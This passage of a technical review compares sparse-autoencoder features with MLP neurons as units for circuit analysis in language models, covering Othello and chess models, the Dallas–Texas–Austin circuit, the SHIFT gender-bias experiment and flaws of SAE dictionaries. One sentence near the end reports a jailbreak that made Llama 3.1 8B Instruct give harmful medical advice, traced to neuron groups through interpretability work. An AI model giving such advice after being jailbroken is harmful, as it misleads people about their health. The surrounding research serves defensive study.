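The result is more consistent with the later scores than it first appears. The 2024 experiment tested features one at a time, as coverage does, and did not test what they could do jointly. One feature that failed the test responded when squares F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were. Such a feature is easy to interpret, but no one would have put it on a list of board properties, and someone searching for the state of F4 would have missed it.

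### Newer dictionaries on the same boards

Newer types of SAE have not changed this much. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces SAEs with several nested dictionaries, where the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations alone, which could discourage the SAEs from splitting general concepts. On the chess and Othello models, they scored about the same as four older types when no more than 150 features were active on average, and somewhat worse above that. The paper notes that 150 active features is a lot for a chess model whose residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

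Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features and an average of 184 to 260 active. Despite this similar sparsity, board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so a poor choice of SAE can lose about half of the board. Coverage reached about 0.5 at best, or about 0.75 when divided by its 0.667 ceiling.

Their main question was whether a model's activations show that a move breaks the rules. They took games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and measured how far the layer-5 residual stream moved between one turn and the next:

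d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖₂

Here z_t is the activation at move t. The detector compares each distance with the usual distance at that point in legal games, then compares the four steps beginning at the suspect move with the four before it. It takes steps that become unusually short from that move on as a sign of a violation. It needs no examples of illegal moves and reached an AUROC of 0.68.

When they measured the distance between vectors of feature strengths instead, several SAE types did better than the raw activations, and the best, a gated SAE, reached 0.75. This modest gain is probably slightly overstated because they picked the best of eight types on the same 500 games. A linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves reached 0.94. The detector uses all 8,192 features at once, so the result is some evidence that an SAE's features can be a better set of axes than the stream's own, but not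 that a few of them would explain how the model tells legal moves from illegal ones.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) makes a stronger claim for SAEs on Othello-GPT. It reports that early layers capture fixed attributes such as the board's edges, while deeper layers track changes in the discs. It also reports that SAEs show this more robustly and with better separation than linear probes, which mainly find features useful for classification. Probes are trained to classify, so this contrast is expected, and it is only weak evidence about whether neurons would have done as well.

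For choosing circuit units, the main gap in this work is that the results Karvonen and colleagues report don't include neurons. Researchers could use the same formula to calculate coverage for the 2,048 MLP activations in each layer of Othello-GPT. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) already uses the chess coverage score on another kind of model. The scores also rate dictionaries, not circuits. They measure what a feature responds to, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show whether the features are useful for further interpretability work.

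### Tracing a flipped disc through features

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) built circuits in a smaller Othello model with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention and MLP layer. For a chosen active feature, they then calculated which earlier features had caused it, without changing any activations.

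For attention, the calculation is exact apart from the dictionaries' own errors, once the attention weights are taken as given. The contribution of feature k at an earlier token j to an attention feature Y at token i, through one head, is

contribution = A_ij · w_k · (e_Y · W_O W_V d_k)

Here A_ij is the head's attention weight from i to j, w_k is the strength of feature k, and d_k is its direction. The head applies the matrices W_V and W_O to each vector it copies, and e_Y is the encoder vector of feature Y. Summing the contributions from all features, tokens and heads gives the input to Y, apart from a constant.

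An MLP's nonlinearity prevents such a simple sum. He and colleagues handle it with what they call Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC). It applies to nonlinear functions of the form x · σ(x), which includes ReLU and SiLU:

ADC(k → Y) = e_Y · W_out [ (W_in w_k d_k) ⊙ σ(W_in x) ]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and x is the MLP's full input. ADC holds the factor σ(W_in x) fixed, as RelP does for SiLU, and splits each neuron's activation among the input features. For example, if two features add 3 and −1 to a SiLU neuron's input, the total is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the activation is about 1.76. ADC attributes about 2.64 of this to the first feature and −0.88 to the second.

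He and colleagues used this to find out how the model notices that a disc has changed colour. In one game, White's move trapped a black disc between two white ones, and a feature in the second MLP layer represented the trapped disc as now belonging to White. Its three largest contributors were features in the first attention layer, each of which had fetched one of the last three moves. Those moves had placed the three discs in the line. The MLP combined the attention features like an AND gate, so the MLP feature became active only because all three discs were in place. One of the attention features drew on two heads at once, so a circuit made of whole heads would not have shown it as one unit.

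A second circuit shows how the model updates earlier information. An attention feature in the third layer represented the state of several neighbouring squares. One head seemed to copy information from the same player's earlier moves, and another from the opponent's, where "mine" has to become "theirs". The mechanism was easy to understand from the three largest contributors, but they accounted for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning, so a faithful circuit would need many more nodes than the diagram shows.

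He and colleagues checked ADC against direct patching, in which they removed one input feature at a time and reran only the MLP. For each of 180 MLP features, they listed the five most important contributors according to each method, then divided the number of contributors on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists that share four of their five contributors score 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four of the five.

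ADC misses features that work by switching neurons off. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b) and pushes an output feature down, so that the output is on if either a or b is present. When both are present, the neuron's input is −1 and its activation is zero, so ADC credits neither and assigns the output to a constant. He and colleagues suspect this happened with one feature in the fifth MLP layer, whose largest contributors were constants from the dictionaries. Chen and colleagues found that gradient methods miss the same kind of OR gate.

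The dictionaries were also a weak basis for small circuits. About 75 percent of their features were never active on a sample of 50,000 inputs, leaving roughly 256 active features per dictionary. In the later MLP layers, the number active on an average token approached 128, the width of the residual stream, so the description was not sparse. He and colleagues acknowledge this and think their sparsity penalty was too small.

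He and colleagues report no faithfulness scores and no numerical comparison with neurons. They could have made that comparison, since they point out that ADC can be divided among individual neurons as easily as among input features, and each MLP had only 512 neurons. Their circuits are good evidence that features can make one step of a computation readable, but not that features do so with fewer units than neurons would need.

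### Neurons that follow simple rules

Some single neurons in the original Othello-GPT are also interpretable. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the second MLP layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. He and colleagues had traced a similar step in the smaller model, where they assigned it to an SAE feature.

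The rule sometimes fails because the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 has the player's own disc, and later layers then have to correct the error. Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT works out the board by adding up many such local rules, each usually right, although they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact method. They describe their results as an interim report.

The evidence is stronger for the second half of the model, which turns the board into legal moves. A move is legal if some line from the chosen square has one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns. They tested each MLP neuron as a detector for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. On 60,000 board positions, 610 of the model's 16,384 MLP neurons (under 4 percent) had an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons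 cover 75.2 percent of the patterns. The figure rises to 90.6 percent with an F1 threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single move.

Lin and colleagues also ablated these neurons to see whether the model uses them. In layers 3 to 6, removing one lowered the probability of its corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percent and barely changed the others. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15 percent, so those neurons suppress legal moves. They suggest that this helps the model give equal probability to all legal moves, which is the best prediction when the games are random.

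The F1 score of 0.99 isn't directly comparable to the SAEs' coverage of about 0.5, because Lin and colleagues scored each neuron against a whole group of patterns. A neuron that detects four equally common patterns that never occur together gets a perfect score for the group. Coverage would score it against each pattern separately, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. An SAE feature for a configuration of squares instead has high precision and low recall for each square. Scoring SAE features against groups of configurations would probably raise their scores too.

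The two studies also looked for different things. Karvonen and colleagues looked for what is on each square, which the model stores in the residual stream, where the coordinate axes have no special role. Lin and colleagues looked for which lines make a move legal, which the MLPs compute from that stored board. A circuit might reasonably use features or supervised directions for the board and neurons for the rules applied to it.

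Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended the search to rules that nobody had written down beforehand. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the true board. Each path that ends in a high activation is a list of conditions joined by "and", and joining those lists with "or" gives the neuron's full description. If the tree predicts the neuron well, the neuron follows a logical rule that can be read from the tree. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons this method found for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which fits with where Lin and colleagues found most of their pattern detectors.

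Neurons may be unusually readable in the model that produced these results. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, is much too large for its task and so can give individual neurons their own rules. A smaller model might have to store its rules in superposition, as language models are thought to do. The model that He and colleagues studied has 1.2 million parameters and only 3,072 MLP neurons, and running the pattern search on it would show whether neurons stay readable at that size.

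## Are feature circuits easier for people to understand and use?

People find single SAE features much easier to interpret than single coordinates of a model's activation vectors, and in one experiment researchers used this interpretability to correct a biased classifier. The case for features over MLP activations is weaker. In the best-known example, a circuit of neurons led to much the same interpretation as a circuit of features, but only after the researchers set aside more than nine-tenths of the neurons.

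These results concern different abilities. A person might be able to describe single units but not follow a whole circuit, or follow a circuit but not change the model's behaviour in a planned way.

### Ratings of single units

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate units from Pythia-70M. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and passages of text with darker shading where the unit was more active. They wrote a description, then rated the unit's interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100. These are the average interpretability ratings:

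| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features that matter in a circuit got higher ratings than random features, while neurons that matter got about the same ratings as random neurons. The gap between features and neurons is therefore wider in circuits than in random samples. The gap also depends on the task. Many of the classifier's features detect gendered pronouns or names, which almost anyone could describe.

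Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledge that this influenced the results and that ratings from a random sample of people would probably vary more. They also noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". This may have lowered the ratings of the agreement features, which are about grammar.

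As in the agreement experiment, the neurons were coordinates of the model's activation vectors, so their low ratings are weak evidence about MLP activations. The ratings are also only impressions, because the study didn't check whether a rater's description could predict when the unit would be active.

### Descriptions written by language models

Automated methods do make that check. One language model is given passages on which a unit is active and proposes a description. A second model is given only the description and predicts how active the unit will be on each token of some text. The description scores well if the predictions match the real activations. For the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues used a published set of such descriptions that keeps the best of 20 candidates for each neuron.

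Automated comparisons of features with MLP activations have given mixed results. For example, in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, transcoder features were better at detecting particular word pairs, while neurons were better at detecting broad concepts.

Even an accurate description of when a unit is active in ordinary text can miss its role in a circuit. Arora and colleagues found clear cases of this when they had Llama add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 (10,000 problems). For every possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron whose attribution scores separated sums ending in that digit from all others, with an AUROC of at least 0.93.

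The best neuron for sums ending in 1 separated them from other sums almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years such as 2017 in texts on US presidents, which at least hints at the digit. A neuron that responds when the tens digit is 6 has a description about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s.

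A check for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9 found almost none except for 2 and 5, the factors of 10. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to have turned up by chance in a search through many candidates. But this method finds a neuron's role only if someone already suspects that role and can label examples for it.

Descriptions of features can be too coarse. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe and group transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. On arithmetic problems, its labels missed structure that researchers already knew was there.

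Sometimes a person can describe a neuron better than an automatic description does by reading the same passages. One of the most influential neurons in Llama's agreement circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" is in layer 19. Its automatic descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. Arora and colleagues read the passages themselves and found a much clearer connection to the plural. The negative activations fall on plural subjects in English, and the positive ones seem to fall, less cleanly, on plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

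### The Texas circuit in neurons and in features

The best-known test of whether people can read a whole circuit uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could have memorized the answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this question through Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoder features and found the two-step route, with groups of features for "Texas" and "say a capital" among the intermediate steps.

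To make an attribution graph readable, someone has to look up what each feature responds to, group related features into "supernodes" and name the groups. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate from the Anthropic study that this can take one to two hours per graph.

The neuron version that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needed hand selection too. Their search kept only neurons whose attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens, and from the 257 neurons in the circuit they picked 23. These are the six groups they made from the 23:

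| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | No further description given |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four descriptions mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | For one of them, words ending in "un" |

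The groups match those in the Anthropic study, but some of their names depend as much on the explanation of the circuit as on the neurons themselves. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and someone who found the "un" neuron on its own would be unlikely to call it "say Austin". The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the 257 that the search selected, so the readable explanation leaves most of them out.

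The steering test multiplied each group's activations by a number α between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Setting α to 0 switches a group off, and a negative value reverses its effect. Five groups changed the model's top prediction in ways that fitted their names. The exception was "state", whose neurons have some of the clearest descriptions. Choosing α separately for each group makes a visible effect easier to get, and values near −4 take the neurons well outside their usual range. The test is therefore good evidence that the groups can influence the answer as their names suggest, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them to that extent.

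A second test used all 50 questions in their dataset and changed only one neuron, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution score. They varied α from 0 to 2, a much milder change. On most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron plays the same role across most questions, and finding it required no dictionary.

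People select units by hand just as heavily in feature graphs as in neuron graphs. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs of transcoder features for Gemma-2-2B, in which human annotators had put an average of 34 features into about seven groups. A typical graph has about 585 features at the pruning level used for this comparison, so the annotators used roughly 6 percent of them. Readers of both kinds of graph evidently find a few dozen units that make sense together and ignore the rest.

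### Grouping and describing units automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues, who built the neuron version of the Texas circuit, later automated the grouping in *ADAG* (2026). They describe each neuron by what it does on the prompts under study instead of by the text that activates it most. They argue that the usual evidence is too local because it covers only the context where a neuron is active and its immediate effect on the next token. In a test on Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

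ADAG instead gives each neuron an attribution profile with two parts. The first lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the likeliest next tokens. To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity a of their first lists and b of their second lists, sets negative values to zero, and combines them:

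similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a is 0.9, but one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely, so b is negative. The formula gives zero, whereas an ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45 and might put the two neurons in the same group. This matters for steering because boosting a group whose members push in opposite directions would make their effects largely cancel out.

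ADAG averages the similarities over the prompts where both neurons appear and splits the neurons into groups. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups. With 16 groups on the state-capitals questions, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every likely next token, compared with 14.4 percent for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

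Language models then write two descriptions of each group, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes. A second model tries to predict the group's attribution profile from each description. For eight groups in the state-capitals circuit, the average correlations between predicted and real values were:

| Description of | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
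| What the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Overall, the automatic descriptions score at least as well as the human ones on this measure. The system keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, which probably helps it. But it did clearly worse on some groups. The human description of what activates the "say Austin" group scored 0.67, and the automatic one scored 0.44.

These descriptions come much closer to a group's causal role than descriptions of its most activating text do. They still rely on gradient estimates, so a steering test remains necessary. They also apply only to the prompts that produced the profiles. A group of neurons labeled "Texas" in these questions may do something quite different in a recipe or a computer program, and a reader couldn't tell that from the label. The main advantage a good dictionary could still offer a reader is features that have one meaning in all contexts,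 so that their labels apply beyond these prompts.

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method for features. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. To compare these groups with the human annotations, they gave a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, only one of them from that group. The model chose correctly 67 percent of the time for the human groups, 81 to 83 percent for automatic groups of similar size, and 22 percent for random groups.

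That test probably favours the automatic method, because it rewards grouping features with similar descriptions, which is how the automatic method forms its groups. Human annotators also consider a feature's position and connections in the graph, so they may have good reasons to group features whose descriptions differ.

The method found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method had missed. Switching off the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. Because the method needs only descriptions, it can also work on neurons, and Patel and colleagues have taken a first step towards comparing features and neurons on the same questions.

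Another pipeline, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Its groups for two circuits about capitals had an average replacement score of 0.53, so nearly half of the influence on the answer ran through parts that the groups didn't explain.

Capitals questions are an easy case because researchers know what to look for. Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model pick the most interesting ones. They reviewed ten by hand and presented two. In one, the prompt is about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicts "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests the model was already preparing to name a river. Two interesting graphs from 1,000 is a low yield, although the automatic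 filter may have discarded other interesting ones.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The strongest evidence that people can use feature circuits is an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed an unwanted signal from a classifier, using a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by detecting gender.

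They trained a linear classifier to predict profession from Pythia-70M's activations on biographies, then used their circuit method to find the 67 features that mattered most to it. After reading the evidence on each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of these was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept features such as one for nursing-related words, including "RN".

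The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts the person's gender, so the ideal value is 50 percent.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
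| Concept keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed almost all the classifier's dependence on gender, and after retraining on the same biased data, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The people judging the features used no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Their descriptions also had to match what the features did in the classifier, because removing features with misleading descriptions would have left the bias in place or destroyed the useful signal.

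A skyline is a comparison given an advantage that the tested method lacks, to show roughly how well the method could do. Here, the skylines used the balanced data, with no human judgement, to choose the 55 units that contributed most to gender accuracy. SHIFT did better than the feature skyline on the worst group, so the skyline isn't a true upper limit. Both got the profession right 88.5 percent of the time overall, so removing the features that people chose must have left the errors more evenly spread over the four groups.

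The comparison with neurons is less convincing. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. These neurons were again coordinates of the model's activation vectors. The neuron skyline's 41.5 percent therefore shows that a few dozen such coordinates are a poor way to isolate gender, but not how well people could do with MLP activations.

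The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the human judgement contributed. The researchers removed 55 features, or 82 percent of the circuit. Even a random choice of 55 would have included most of the gender features, but the experiment didn't test one for comparison. The judges had also designed the task, so they knew to look for gender. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong with a classifier would have a harder job.

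The concept-keyword method uses no units and gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and each of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It reached 67.7 percent accuracy on the worst group, closer to SHIFT's score than to the neuron skyline's. Arora and colleagues note that in later work, supervised methods have often outperformed sparse dictionaries in practical uses. But methods that need labels separating the wanted signal from the unwanted one wouldn't work in SHIFT's setting, because gender and profession always coincide in the training data.

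Part of the human work in SHIFT may soon be automated. *Circuit Oracle* uses language-model agents to answer questions about attribution graphs of transcoder features, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. It was tested partly on detecting such features in the circuits of simple classifiers.

Neuron circuits can guide interventions too. Arora and colleagues report that ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. Steering these groups changed the model's behaviour. The ADAG experiments use only neurons, and the SHIFT experiments compared features only with output coordinates, so neither shows whether someone with a misbehaving model should start with features or with MLP activations.

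## Why do the results depend on the quality of the dictionary?

A circuit of SAE features can only include features that are in its dictionary. Neurons are part of the model, but the dictionary comes from a separate training run, which may have gone well or badly.

Researchers have documented the flaws of dictionaries in detail, mostly by testing dictionaries in isolation. The claim that a given flaw makes circuits worse is based more often on argument than on measurement.

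### What the dictionary leaves out

The Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues mostly missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance of the activations. Even a small gap can matter, because variance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, not how much the model relies on it. As an invented example, suppose an activation has a total variance of 100, and the subject's number shifts it by +1 or −1 along one direction, which therefore has a variance of 1. A dictionary that captures everything except this direction explains 99 percent of the variance. But if later layers multiply the direction by 3 to choose between "is" and "are", the reconstruction loses that whole effect.

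Losses also compound from layer to layer. If each of six residual-stream dictionaries preserves 90 percent of a signal and nothing restores the rest, about 53 percent remains after the sixth.

Explained variance is a poor guide even to whether an SAE has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 features each and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common.

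This fits Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs did badly on the late layers in the indirect object identification (IOI) task because each individual name is rare in the training text.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error consists of. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and looked for the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation:

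ε(x) ≈ Bx

On tokens not used to fit it, this map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Small random errors would not be so predictable. Engels and colleagues infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations.

In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider at a fixed sparsity, but the nonlinear part, which the map can't predict, stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. It also looked less like a sum of missing features. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for an SAE trained on the linear part, and the features of the first SAE were about five points less interpretable. Those differences are small, so the stronger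 evidence that the two parts differ is that wider dictionaries reduced the nonlinear part little or not at all.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, so a circuit for a task that depends on those tokens will probably still have large error nodes even with a much bigger dictionary.

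The error can be reduced, but not by much. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful search cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier in the model predicted up to about 10 percent of the error. This could help with circuits directly by letting researchers trace a little of an error node back to features.

### One concept in many features, or in the wrong one

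A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still divide it into poorly chosen features. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one general feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a lowercase "l". This split causes little trouble, because both features are readable and a person can combine them.

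Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to track a concept but is inactive on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific feature has absorbed its direction. Chanin and colleagues found this by asking Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. In layer 3, one SAE feature detects words that begin with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for "short" is active instead.

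The "short" feature is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature is. But it is about five times as active on this word, so it adds about as much of that direction to the residual stream as the general feature does. Ablating the "short" feature harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, so the feature for this one word was carrying the model's information about its first letter.

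The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Every input with "short" also has "starts with S", so an SAE that represents them separately needs two active features. If it merges both directions into the "short" feature and switches off the "starts with S" feature on those inputs, it reconstructs them equally well with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known, orthogonal features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general one. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so training the SAE better would not prevent it.

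To see how the two flaws affect a circuit, suppose a model has to name the first letter of 100 words that begin with S. On each word, the "starts with S" direction adds 1 to the logit difference, and a search keeps the features whose average effect is at least 0.05.

| How the dictionary represents "starts with S" | Average effect per feature | What the search finds | Nodes needed for all 100 words |
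|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for all the words | 1.00 | 1 node, which covers 100 words | 1 |
| Ten features, each for 10 words | 0.10 | 10 nodes, which cover 100 words | 10 |
| One general feature for 80 words and a separate feature for each of the other 20 | 0.80 for the general feature, 0.01 for each of the others | 1 node, which covers 80 words | 21 |

Splitting makes the circuit ten times larger, and raising the threshold to 0.2 would remove all ten features, so the circuit would lose the concept. Absorption gives a circuit that looks very good, with one readable node and a faithfulness of 0.80, but that score averages 1 on 80 words and 0 on the other 20. Ablating the node would have no effect on those 20 words. Lowering the threshold wouldn't recover the feature for a word missing from the search sentences, because the search would never have scored that feature.

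Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They argue that absorption may greatly increase the number of features needed to describe a behaviour, but they measured classification and the effects of single features, not circuit size. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the general feature is inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates. First letters may be an unusually bad case, though, because an SAE can memorize every word as an exception. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, has since adopted a version of the measure.

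### Width, sparsity, site and training method

Researchers training an SAE choose its training data, width, sparsity, training method and the place in the model it reads from. Improving one property of the dictionary often worsens another.

Of these choices, the data made the clearest difference to a task, as the gap between task-trained and general-text SAEs on IOI showed.

A wider SAE is more likely to have a separate feature for a rare concept, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. Standard scores can fail to show the effects of changing the width. Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equal on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, but differed on the scores that compared them with the true board. The same study introduced p-annealing, which starts with the usual penalty on the sum of feature strengths and gradually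 moves towards a penalty on the number of active features. This method improved both kinds of score.

SAEs work best at moderate sparsity, at least for detecting first letters. SAEs with very few active features per token learned features that were usually right when active but missed many cases. With many active features, they caught more cases but were wrong more often. The best F1 scores came at 25 to 50 active features in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and at 50 to 100 in the second half. No SAE did as well as a linear probe trained on labels.

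For the training method, the most systematic comparison is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained many SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and checked which features came back. A feature counted as stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more), and as unstable if at most 5 percent did. These are some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE:

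| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The oldest type of sparse autoencoder is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU is a reasonable compromise, since it nearly matches TopK on variance and has a third as many unstable features as TopK. Within TopK, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible. Absorption also becomes rarer with more active features, so no single sparsity setting is best on every measure.

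Dictionary quality also varies by layer. Instability was generally lower in deeper layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2, though not always in Pythia. A circuit that spans many layers therefore combines dictionaries of quite different quality.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If two people train SAEs on the same activations and find different features, they will draw different circuits for the same behaviour. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features can differ. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000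 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in another SAE had a vague description about small groups of characters. Each dictionary leaves out interpretable features that another would have found.

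Gerasimov and colleagues give some reason to worry less about whether features reappear across training runs. In their main experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors. They also used a different model and trained on the residual stream.

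The unstable features, those that didn't reappear, also mattered less. Masking stable features reduced the variance explained and raised the model's prediction loss much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer. Automatic descriptions more often tied them to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and more often tied stable features to phrases and grammatical roles.

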